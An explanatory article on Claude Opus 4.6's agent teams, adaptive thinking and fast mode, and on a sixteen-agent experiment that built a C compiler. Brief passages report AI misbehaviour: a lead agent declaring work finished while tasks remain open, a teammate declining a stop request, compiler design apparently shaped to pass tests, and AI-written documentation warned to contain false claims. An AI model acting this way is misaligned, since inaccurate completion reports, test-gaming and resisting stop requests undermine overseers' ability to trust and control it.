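# Agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode in Claude Opus 4.6

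## What did Anthropic release with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, on 5 February 2026. The company presented it as better at programming than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, and able to work on one task for longer. The release introduced two features: agent teams, which let several copies of Claude share a programming job, and adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason before it acts. On 7 February, Anthropic added fast mode, which runs the same model with output up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price. All three features are relevant to long, multi-step programming tasks that a person hands over to the model.

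### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself can only return text. To change software, it needs another program, called a harness, that opens files, runs commands and controls what text the model receives. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming. It runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and gives the model tools for reading and editing files, searching a project and running commands.

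The model and the harness take turns. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model thinks, then either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the harness runs it and sends back the conversation with the result added, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the user can interrupt at any point.

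Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the result to the user in one line. A bigger request, such as restructuring the login code and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent. Without a cap, the model continues until it judges the job done, which can take a long time on a vague request like "improve this codebase".

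### Tokens, context and the price of a long session

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Opus 4.6 kept Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million tokens read (input) and $25 per million tokens written (output). The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, the window holds the user's messages, file contents, command output and standing instructions, and it does not empty between turns. A single long file or command output can add thousands of tokens.

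The bill grows faster than the conversation because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, runs for 50 turns, and grows by 2,000 tokens between turns. The model processes 118,000 tokens on the last turn and 3.45 million over all 50, which costs $17.25 at $5 per million.

The prompt cache removes most of this cost. Anthropic stores its processing of text the model has already read and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. Cached input for Opus 4.6 cost $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the ordinary price, plus a charge for storage, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. With a cache that never misses, the model in the example session reads 118,000 tokens fresh, for 59 cents, and takes the other 3.33 million from the cache for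 $1.67. The input bill falls from $17.25 to about $2.26 before storage. If the model writes 500 tokens a turn, output adds about 63 cents, so rereading still accounts for more than half of the total. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in *Claude Opus 4.8* that cache reads make up a large share of the cost of long-running agent work. The later Opus 5.5 is cheaper, at $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million cached input tokens.

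### What slowed long tasks down

Before February 2026, a Claude Code session mostly did one thing at a time. The harness can run several read-only tools at once within a turn, but it runs edits and commands one after another to avoid conflicts, and the model must wait for the results before choosing its next step. This works well for a bug hunt, where each discovery determines what to look at next, but much less well for reviewing ten unrelated parts of a large program, because nine have to wait while the model reads the tenth.

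Claude Code already had a partial remedy in subagents, helpers that the model starts inside a session. Each subagent works in its own context window and returns a summary, which keeps the details of its work out of the main conversation. But subagents return their results only to the agent that asked for them, as heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams* explains, so two subagents with related problems could not share findings directly. A user could also open several sessions by hand, but then had to divide the work and pass information between them.

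Extended thinking is reasoning text that the model writes before or between its visible actions. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes it as an aid for complex tasks. Before Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote in announcing the model, developers had only a "binary choice" between turning thinking on and off. Turning it on also meant setting a thinking budget, which *Extended thinking* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a seller of access to Claude, defines as the most tokens the model may use for reasoning. The sample request in Anthropic's own *Extended thinking*, documentation from October 2025, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a budget of 10,000 tokens within a total response limit of 16,000.

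A fixed ceiling suits agent work badly because the steps need such different amounts of thought. Renaming a variable takes hardly any and tracing a rare crash may take a great deal, but the developer had to set the ceiling before knowing which was coming. "Binary" does overstate how crude the older controls were, since Anthropic already had an effort parameter, which sets how much work the model puts into a response. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* reports that Opus 4.6 made that parameter generally available and added a new top level.

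Users also had to wait for the model to write its output. A language model produces one token at a time, and the harness cannot apply an edit until the model has finished writing it. This delay may not matter to someone who leaves a job running overnight. But someone debugging a live system, who needs each answer before asking the next question, has to wait for the model on every turn, in addition to the time the tests take.

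### The first week of February

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor in coding tools, launched a desktop app for its coding agent, Codex, on Monday 2 February, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) places the launch in the context of growing competition with Claude Code. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* calls the app a "command center for agents" and describes agents that run in separate threads, sorted by project, while the user switches between them.

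Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on Thursday, 5 February, at almost the same time as OpenAI released an updated coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) notes that both companies had shipped tools for multiple agents that week. heise online likens agent teams to OpenAI's Codex app. Both run agents in parallel, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to who coordinates them. OpenAI described people directing and supervising their agents, whereas in an agent team one Claude session assigns the tasks and collects the results.

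Anthropic released agent teams as a research preview, its label for a feature that may still change. Users had to turn them on through a setting with "experimental" in its name, and Anthropic warned in the Claude Code changelog that the feature used a lot of tokens. The company recommended teams for work that splits into independent parts and involves more reading than writing, such as reviewing a codebase. A day after the release, Anthropic fixed a crash that occurred when the agent-teams setting changed.

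Adaptive thinking came out the same day with four effort levels: low, medium, high (the default) and max. Developers no longer had to set a thinking budget, and the model could also reason between tool calls. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* recommends it over a fixed budget for Opus 4.6.

The release also included two beta features for long tasks. One expanded the context window from 200,000 tokens in Opus 4.5 to one million, with a higher price for prompts above 200,000. The other, context compaction, replaced the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation neared a set length, 150,000 tokens by default.

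Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that program through a terminal. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, but found it worse than Opus 4.5 at following instructions, avoiding invented answers and reasoning over long contexts. Because the new model and the new features came out on the same day, a programmer who saw Claude Code finish a longer job that February could not easily tell which was responsible.

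Anthropic released fast mode on 7 February, again as a research preview. Willison's blog note *Claude* (2026), from the same day, quotes Anthropic as saying its own teams had been building with the faster version. Claude Code users turned it on by typing /fast, and it cost six times the standard price once an introductory discount ended. GitHub's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview* (2026) announced it the same day for business customers of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, developers could join a waiting list to call fast mode from their own programs, but customers who reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could not use it.

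### Claude Code and the interface beneath it

Some of these features belonged to Claude Code and others to Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which outside programs use to send requests to Claude. News coverage tended to present them all as abilities of Opus 4.6. Claude Code also uses the API, sending it the conversation and acting on the reply.

Agent teams are a feature of Claude Code, the harness that runs and coordinates several sessions, each with its own context window and token costs. A company that had built its own coding agent on the API could get the better model by switching to Opus 4.6 on launch day, but would have had to write the coordination for agent teams itself.

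Adaptive thinking, effort levels, compaction for developers and the million-token context window are API features. A developer who calls Claude directly sets them in each request. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, the software fills in any settings the user leaves open, including the effort level. Because of these defaults, the same model can do more or less thinking in Claude Code than when a developer calls it directly.

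Fast mode is a different API configuration in which Anthropic serves the same model but favours speed over cost. The /fast command is only Claude Code's switch for it, so GitHub could offer fast mode in Copilot without using Claude Code. This is also why Anthropic's *Fast mode* treats speed and effort as separate settings that users can combine. Fast mode doesn't change the model's quality, and for simple jobs the guide suggests pairing it with a lower effort level to get the quickest replies.

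## How do several Claude instances work as one team?

An agent team is a group of Claude Code sessions that work on one project, with one session in charge. The lead is the session the user already has open in the terminal. It starts the other sessions, called teammates, and divides the work among them. Each teammate runs the same loop of model and tools as any other Claude Code session. The sessions coordinate through a few files on the user's computer, which hold a list of members, a list of tasks and a mailbox for each agent.

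Programmers were trying to work this way before Anthropic released the feature. Osmani (2026) recounts in *Claude Code Swarms* that some had found the unreleased code inside Claude Code, and others had built rough versions from subagents and scripts. They called the result a swarm.

### Starting a team

Agent teams are off until the user sets CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS, an environment variable (a named value that a program looks up as it runs), to 1. Without this setting, Claude neither starts teammates nor proposes them, according to Anthropic's official guide, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, as of October 2026. A team also needs an interactive session, with a person at the terminal. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, Claude can use subagents but not teammates.

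The user then describes the job and the team in ordinary language. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user wants a tool for tracking TODO comments, the notes programmers leave in code about unfinished work. The user asks for three teammates to explore the design: one on how people would use the tool, one on its technical structure and one as devil's advocate. The user can also specify how many teammates to start and which model each runs on. Otherwise Claude picks the number, and the teammates usually run on the lead's model.

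The lead starts a teammate with the Agent tool, which it also uses to start subagents. When agent teams are on, including a name in the call opens a full session under that name instead of starting a subagent. The exceptions are a fork, which copies the current conversation, and a call that asks for an isolated copy of the project. The name serves as the teammate's address, and Claude Code adds it to a list of members that every teammate can read to see who else is on the team.

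By default, teammates run "in-process", meaning inside the lead's terminal program. A panel below the prompt lists them, and the user can open any of them to read its work and type instructions to it directly. Each teammate can instead have its own pane, which requires tmux or iTerm2, programs that can split a terminal window. The choice also affects how long a teammate can run, because an in-process teammate stops when the lead's program exits.

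### What a teammate receives

A new teammate loads what any session in that project would load: CLAUDE.md, which holds the project owners' standing instructions for Claude; MCP servers, which connect Claude to outside tools and data; and skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. The lead also writes it a starting prompt.

Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history. If the user spent half an hour explaining to the lead why an earlier design failed, a teammate won't have that information unless the lead puts it in the starting prompt. Anthropic's example of a sufficiently detailed prompt is for a security reviewer. It names the folder to examine, lists three things to concentrate on, states that the application keeps its login tokens in a certain kind of browser cookie, and requests a severity rating for each problem. The reviewer could have worked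 out the cookie detail from the code, but not a decision that existed only in the lead's conversation.

Osmani argues that language models do worse as their context fills up, even well short of the limit, because irrelevant material makes it harder to attend to what matters. In Osmani's example, a single agent reworking the login code of three services gets perhaps 60% of the way before it starts mixing up details from different steps, though that figure is an impression, not a measurement. Osmani's reasoning explains why teammates start with so little context. A teammate fixing a page layout doesn't need three hours of planning discussion, and a short, complete brief serves it better.

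A user who often needs the same kind of teammate, such as a security reviewer, can write a role definition once and have the lead start teammates from it. The same definitions work for subagents, though some parts work differently in a team. A definition's list of permitted tools applies to a teammate, but its list of skills does not. If the teammate runs in-process, Claude Code adds the definition's written instructions to the standard ones. If the teammate has its own pane, Claude Code replaces the standard instructions with those in the definition. The same security reviewer may therefore behave differently after the user switches display modes.

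Teammates also use the lead's effort level by default. Anthropic (2026) narrowed this default in the changelog for 3 November, so a teammate on a different model from the lead now uses the effort level saved for that model, or the model's default. Once a teammate has started, the user cannot change its model or turn its fast mode on or off.

### The task list

The lead breaks the job into tasks and writes them to a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on others, and no teammate can claim it until those are complete. When a teammate marks a task as completed, Claude Code unblocks the tasks that were waiting for it. According to the developer blog alexop.dev, the work proceeds in waves, and completing one set of tasks unblocks the next.

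The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate, for example at the user's request. A teammate that has just finished a task can also take the next pending one that is unowned and unblocked, which Anthropic calls self-claiming. If one teammate finishes several small tasks while another is stuck on a large one, the faster teammate can continue down the list without waiting for the lead to assign more work.

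Self-claiming could lead two teammates to start the same task, a common problem when several programs share data. Suppose two teammates finish at almost the same moment, read the list, and see that task 7 is free. To keep both from starting on it, Claude Code uses a file lock, which allows only one process at a time to make a change. The teammate that gets the lock records its claim on task 7 and releases the lock. When the other teammate's turn comes, task 7 already has an owner, so that teammate has to take a different task.

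Some sessions lack the tools for reading and updating the list. Agents in those sessions have to coordinate through messages alone.

### Mailboxes and messages

Every agent on the team has a mailbox, which is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. To message the interface teammate, the server teammate calls a messaging tool with the recipient's name and the text. Claude Code writes the message to the recipient's mailbox file and then delivers it to the recipient's conversation, so agents don't have to keep checking for mail. An agent can't message the whole team at once, so it must send four messages to reach four teammates.

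Claude Code reports a message as sent only after writing it to the mailbox file. If the disk is full, for example, the sender gets an error and can try again. When Claude Code reads a mailbox, it checks every entry, removes any in the wrong format and delivers the rest. A label on each message identifies it as coming from another Claude session, so a teammate cannot pass off its own message as the user's approval.

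When a teammate finishes and stops, it automatically sends the lead a notice with its final answer. If an error in Anthropic's API ended its turn, the notice contains a failure report and the error text. The lead may be managing several teammates at once, so these notices save it from having to check on each one. A new message from the lead or another teammate restarts a stopped teammate with its earlier conversation intact.

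Messaging between teammates in tmux panes appears not to have worked properly at launch. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.33* lists a fix that let these teammates send and receive messages. It is a copy of the release notes for the version after the one that introduced teams. Early users who chose separate panes may therefore have found that their teammates couldn't message each other.

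### One feature, from request to result

alexop.dev gives the example of a user who wants a new dashboard and asks for one teammate on the server code, one on the interface and one on the tests. Suppose the dashboard is to show a shop's daily sales. The work might then go as follows.

The lead reads the relevant parts of the project and creates three tasks. Task 1 is the server code that adds up the sales and returns the totals. Task 2 is the page that displays them. Task 3 is a set of tests that load the page with sample data and check the numbers, and it depends on tasks 1 and 2. The lead then starts three teammates, named server, interface and tests. It states in each starting prompt which folders the teammate may edit and what format the sales data will have. The server and interface teammates need to be told the format because neither can see the conversation in which the lead and the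 user agreed on it.

The server teammate claims task 1 and the interface teammate claims task 2, so both tasks move to "in progress". The tests teammate cannot claim task 3 yet. It can read the project's existing tests to prepare, but after that it has nothing to do, so it stops and notifies the lead.

Partway through, the server teammate finds that the shop's database stores prices in cents. It decides to return the totals in cents too and messages the interface teammate, which changes its page to divide by 100. If the two had been subagents of the February kind, the server agent could have reported this only to the agent that started it, probably at the end of its work. By then the interface agent might have finished a page that showed every sale at a hundred times its value.

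When the server teammate completes task 1, task 3 remains blocked because task 2 is unfinished. Once the interface teammate completes task 2, Claude Code unblocks task 3. The lead receives notice that the interface teammate has stopped and messages the tests teammate, which claims task 3, writes the tests and runs them. One test fails because the server code counts refunded orders as sales. The tests teammate describes the failure in a mailbox message to the server teammate, which starts working again and corrects its own file. The tests then pass, and the tests teammate marks task 3 as completed. The lead reads the three teammates' final answers and gives the user one summary.

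All three teammates edited the same folder on the user's computer, each in its own part, so nobody had to merge three versions of the program at the end. Sharing a folder also causes one of the feature's worst limits.

The dependency also limits how much time the team can save. If the server code takes 30 minutes, the page 20 and the tests 15, a single session needs 65 minutes. The team needs at least 45, because the tests cannot start until both the server code and the page are finished. A fourth teammate would not shorten that unless the lead could split the server code.

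### How teams differ from subagents

Like a subagent, each teammate works in its own context window. A subagent returns its result to the agent that started it, while a teammate stays on the team, takes more tasks from the list and can keep exchanging messages with the others.

With subagents, the main agent plans the work, assigns each piece and collects each result. In a team, the lead sets up the work and gathers the results at the end, but the teammates coordinate much of the work among themselves. Anthropic recommends subagents for focused jobs where only the result matters, and teams when the agents need to share findings and challenge one another's conclusions.

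Anthropic's guide uses a debugging example to show when teammates benefit from talking to each other. An application closes after one message instead of staying connected, for unknown reasons. The user asks for five teammates, each with a different theory, and tells them to try to disprove one another's. A single agent tends to stop looking once it finds one plausible explanation. According to Anthropic, the theory that survives the debate is "much more likely to be the actual root cause". The guide gives no test results for that claim, and five copies of one model may well share the same blind spots. Still, subagents that report only to their caller could not hold such a debate.

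This contrast was sharper in February 2026 than it is now. On 10 June, Anthropic allowed subagents to start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep, and by October, subagents that Claude had named could message each other too. Sessions that a user has opened by hand can now exchange messages without forming a team. Unlike a teammate, a subagent can also work in its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files managed by the version-control program git. Only a team still combines full, lasting sessions, a list of tasks that they can claim for themselves, and a lead that supervises them. Anthropic's guide now advises readers to check whether a lighter option would do before setting up a team.

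### Where the limits come from

Anthropic publishes a list of the feature's known limits. Most follow from design choices about where the teammates run, where they write, and who may manage them.

Claude Code cannot restore in-process teammates, which is the most awkward limitation for long jobs. If the user closes a session and later resumes it, the lead gets its conversation back and the task list is still on disk, but the teammates are gone because they ran inside the program that closed. The lead's conversation still describes them as working, so it may send messages to teammates that no longer exist. The user has to tell the lead to start new ones, which begin without their predecessors' conversations. The same problem arises when the user rewinds the lead to an earlier point. This is a serious gap because Anthropic promotes teams for large pieces of work, which are the most likely to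 run past the end of a working day.

Teammates can overwrite each other's work because they share a folder. The file lock protects the task list but not the project's code, so two teammates with different tasks can open the same file, and whichever saves last may erase the other's change. In the dashboard example, this could happen if both the server code and the interface had to register the new page in one central settings file. In a comparison of ways to run agents side by side, Anthropic explains that agent teams do not put teammates in separate worktrees, and tells users to divide the work so that each teammate owns different files. This is sound advice for a new feature with clean boundaries, but it is hard to follow in an old program where most changes touch the same few files. For overlapping edits, subagents in worktrees are safer, though somebody must then merge the copies.

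Task status can become outdated because teammates report it themselves. A teammate may finish the code but fail to mark the task as completed, which leaves every task that depends on it blocked. If the interface teammate had done this with task 2, the tests teammate would have waited indefinitely even though the page was finished. The automatic notice to the lead gives some protection because it arrives when the teammate stops, whether or not the list is up to date. Anthropic suggests that the user check whether the work is complete, then correct the list or ask the lead to remind the teammate.

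A teammate cannot start teammates of its own, because only the lead manages the team. Osmani says this restriction is deliberate and prevents endless chains of agents starting agents, runaway costs, and a loss of human oversight. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic lets subagents nest five levels deep, which shows that a fixed depth limit can also stop an endless chain. Cost and oversight explain the rule better, since every teammate is a full session and someone has to keep track of it. A teammate can start subagents, but an in-process teammate has to wait for them to finish, because their work could not continue if the lead's program closed.

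The lead is fixed for a related reason. Claude Code ties the team to the session that started it. The team's folder is named after that session's ID, and that session receives the notices from stopped teammates and teammates' requests for permission. The user cannot promote a teammate to lead, even if the lead's context has filled up with old material and a teammate understands the job better. A session can run only one team and cannot share it with another session.

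The lead is an ordinary Claude session and can make mistakes. It sometimes starts writing code when it should be waiting for its teammates, or declares the job finished while tasks remain open. The user can correct it by telling it to wait or to keep going. Teammates can also stop after an error, and the user then has to give them new instructions or have the lead start a replacement. Shutting a teammate down can take a while because it first finishes its current request or command, and it may refuse the lead's request to stop if it gives a reason.

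### What changed between February and October

Agent teams were still experimental and off by default in Anthropic's guide of October 2026, more than eight months after their release. The main limits were also the same ones Osmani listed on release day in February: teammates are missing after a session is resumed, task status can be out of date, each session can have only one team, and teams cannot be nested. The changes since then mostly concern how a team begins and ends.

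| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Research preview, off by default | Experimental, off by default |
| Setting up | The lead creates a team, then starts teammates | Every session has one team ready from the start |
| Ending | The user has the lead stop the teammates, then clean up | Claude Code cleans up when the session ends |
| Keeping the lead from coding | "Delegate mode" limits it to coordination | The user tells it to wait for its teammates |
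| Messages between subagents | None; each reports to its caller | Subagents with names can message each other |

In February, the user had to ask the lead to clean up the team. Cleanup failed if any teammate was still running, and a teammate that tried to do it could leave files disorganized. On 15 June, Anthropic removed the two tools the lead had used to create and delete teams. From then on, each session with the feature on automatically had a single team, and the lead only had to start a teammate by name. Claude Code now deletes the team's list of members when the session ends and keeps the task list for a later session.

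This made teams easier to use but took a decision away from the user. Claude Almanac's *Agent Teams*, a third-party copy of the spring documentation, says that Claude could suggest a team but would not create one without the user's approval. By October, Anthropic was warning that teams can form when nobody has asked for one. Claude sometimes names an ordinary subagent so it can message it later. With agent teams on, a named subagent starts as a teammate, and Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm. This probably changed because creating a team is no longer a separate step, so naming a subagent is enough.

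A user who turned on agent teams for one large job and left the feature on may get a team during routine work, which uses more tokens. This is easy to miss because subagents and teammates appear in the same panel. Claude may also start subagents when the user wanted a team, and the user then has to ask again and say "agent team" explicitly.

Setting the variable to 0 in Claude Code's settings file turns teams off again. The change takes effect the next time Claude names a subagent, without a restart. A project's own settings or an employer's central settings can turn teams back on. With teams off, Claude can still name its subagents and message them by name.

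## What happened when sixteen Claudes built a C compiler?

On the day Anthropic released agent teams, it also published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted this one to be able to compile the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system and contains millions of lines of C.

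Carlini called his method "agent teams", but it differed from the feature that Claude Code users received that day. His team had no lead, and its members could not send each other messages. Each agent ran in an endless loop in its own container, an isolated environment that works like a separate computer. The agents coordinated only through a shared code repository and some text files. The experiment is therefore evidence of what many copies of Opus 4.6 could do together on a suitable task, but it did not test the product's task list or mailboxes.

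### A loop, a repository and a folder of locks

The loop was a few lines of script that started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waited for the session to end and started another. The prompt told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Carlini turned off Claude Code's requests for permission, so no one had to be present. In one case he reports, an agent stopped the loop by accidentally running a command that killed its own script.

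The project's master copy was in a shared git repository. Each agent copied it into its own container, worked there, merged in the other agents' changes and sent the result back. To claim a task, an agent added a file such as parse_if_statement.txt to the current_tasks folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim because the master copy had changed in the meantime, and that agent had to choose another task.

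The agents chose their own tasks, usually taking whatever problem seemed most obvious to do next. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep notes on what it had tried. Each agent had its own copy of the code, so two could edit the same file without immediately overwriting each other's work, which teammates in the product cannot safely do. They had to merge their versions afterwards, and conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could handle them.

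### What it cost

The agents wrote the compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, in nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, an average of about a million read and 70,000 written per session. The work cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents a line.

The agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten or fifteen tokens, so nearly all the output must have gone into thinking, commands, tests, documentation and code that the agents later replaced.

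The bill is also about $6,500 higher than the token counts would produce at Opus 4.6's standard uncached prices, which come to $10,000 for input and $3,500 for output. Carlini does not itemise the total, but the 2 billion input tokens may leave out text that the agents reread from the prompt cache. At 50 cents per million tokens, $6,500 would pay for 13 billion tokens of rereading. The higher price for prompts above 200,000 tokens may also have contributed.

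Carlini considered $20,000 a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler himself. But that figure covers only model usage, not his own time, most of which he spent building the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment.

### Why the team got stuck on Linux

At first the work was easy to divide, because a compiler test suite contains many small, independent programs and each agent could work on a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source project to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

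Sixteen agents were no more useful than one on the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the other agents' fixes.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again with GCC, a widely used compiler. He wrote a test program that randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, Claude's compiler had miscompiled at least one of them, and the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

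Suppose Claude's compiler gets 100 files and the kernel fails. The agent gives 50 of them back to GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the faulty file is among those 50. If it still fails, at least one of the other 50 is faulty. About seven rounds of halving will find a faulty file. Meanwhile, another agent has started with a different random selection and will probably find a different bug.

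Some failures appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair. Halving can miss these, because the kernel works if GCC compiles either file. Carlini had to add a search for pairs that failed together.

The method depended on having a finished compiler that was interchangeable, file by file, with the one the agents were writing. Someone building a new kind of product usually has no such counterpart. For them, the more useful lesson is that extra agents help only while there are separate problems to work on, and that a person may have to find a way to divide the work into such problems.

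### Tests written for Claude

Carlini's main advice is to make the tests nearly perfect, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs and watched for mistakes that required new tests. Near the end, Claude often broke existing features when it added new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on each change and stricter rules about passing them.

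He also designed the tests' output for a language model to read. Thousands of lines of results would have filled the context window, so the tests printed a few lines at most and saved the details to a log file. In the log, the word ERROR appeared on the same line as the cause, so one text search would find both.

Claude also has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could tell when it had broken something.

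Each new session started in a fresh container with no context about the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed guides and progress notes for later sessions. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reviewed the code and found a guide in each of the compiler's 32 source directories.

Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement functions that a project already has. Others worked on the compiler's speed, design and documentation, and on the efficiency of the programs it produced. Carlini does not report how much these roles contributed. Even with an agent working on efficiency, the slowness of the compiled programs remained one of the compiler's clearest weaknesses.

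### What the compiler could and could not do

The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a deliberately difficult suite from GCC.

Claude's compiler still relied on GCC for some steps. An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and GCC's linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Claude had started writing its own versions of both, but they were still buggy.

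Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's standard. He tried hard to fix several of the limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Claude continued to work on the compiler after the post appeared. In the README of the project's public repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, Claude reports that the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default, and that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests with them. These would be substantial improvements, but the README includes one paragraph by a human, who advises against using the compiler and warns that Claude's documentation may contain false claims.

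### What outsiders found

Anthropic published the code, so other programmers could test it. Within hours, one reported that the README's example, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The compiler could not find two standard files it needed.

The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) describes a larger test from 8 February. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of the kernel without an error, but the build then failed with 40,784 linking errors. The tester used GCC for the 16-bit stage and for assembly-language files, but did not switch on the GCC assembler and linker that Carlini had used for everything else, so the failure does not refute Carlini's result. It fits his warning that Claude's own assembler and linker were unreliable.

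The same tester compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations. The results were identical, but Claude's version took 2 hours and 6 minutes and GCC's took 10.3 seconds, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. That makes Claude's version 737 times slower. About 98% of its time went on a single query, which ran 158,000 times slower than in GCC's version.

The tester attributes the slowdown to each step being roughly ten times slower, with the delay compounding over a billion steps. But such delays don't compound, because if every step takes ten times as long, so does the whole query. More likely, an error in the compiled program made SQLite search far less efficiently, although the test does not establish this.

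Other programs slowed down much less. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports that a simulator ran 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version and 12% faster than its unoptimised one. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is an April Fools' satire, but its measurements are real. Across eight programs from a standard processor benchmark, performance fell by more than 70% on average, so a typical program took over three times as long. One of the eight repeatedly crashed on an Arm processor. A threefold slowdown is a fairer summary than the 737-fold one, but it is still a poor result for a compiler.

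Reviewers disagreed about whether the compiler worked in general or only passed its tests. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He considered it a milestone that an AI system could keep so many connected parts consistent, but saw nothing new in the design. Some choices looked to him like ways to pass tests where a human would have written a general solution, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

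John Regehr (2026) tested something close to that prediction. His research group created Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that look for compiler errors by generating random C programs. In an earlier test, Claude's compiler silently produced wrong programs for 14 of 101 Csmith inputs and 5 of 101 YARPGen inputs. Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failure to a few lines of code and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the cause. Many of the bugs involved conversions between integer types, such as signed to unsigned.

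After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no more wrong results on about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then about 200,000 Csmith programs. Both tools use only part of C, but the result still counts against Lattner's more pessimistic reading. If the agents had built the whole design around their tests, 11 small repairs would probably not have been enough. Regehr was impressed by the result, but he called the bugs basic mistakes that a serious compiler would not contain. He wrote that for people who work on production compilers, Claude's compiler was not "even a useful prototype".

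Lattner also questioned the term "clean-room", which Carlini used because Claude had no internet access. In software, the term usually means the programmers have not seen the product they are recreating. Lattner argued that Claude's training data included GCC and LLVM, the project Clang belongs to, and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Other observers found files that closely resembled existing ones. Lattner had learned from earlier compilers himself and did not object to Claude doing so, but he thought the law was unclear about where learning ends and copying begins.

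### Later projects with newer models

Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. These results suggest that the better model mattered a great deal, but Carlini does not report how a single Opus 4.6 agent would have done, so his experiment cannot show how much using a team helped.

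Three later projects attempted work on a similar scale, though none repeated the experiment exactly. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write another C compiler in Rust using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) asked one Claude Code session to write a small operating system and all the tools needed to build it. *Ginux* (Kurtzer) describes a new kernel that can run existing Linux programs.

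| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of code | Most demanding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 16 at once, Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks | 100,000 | Compiles Linux, with help from GCC |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,019 short sessions, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 123 hours | 219,676 | Compiles SQLite |
| Monperrus | One session, Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.2 hours of activity | 6,430 (build tools only) | Compiles itself and a small operating system |
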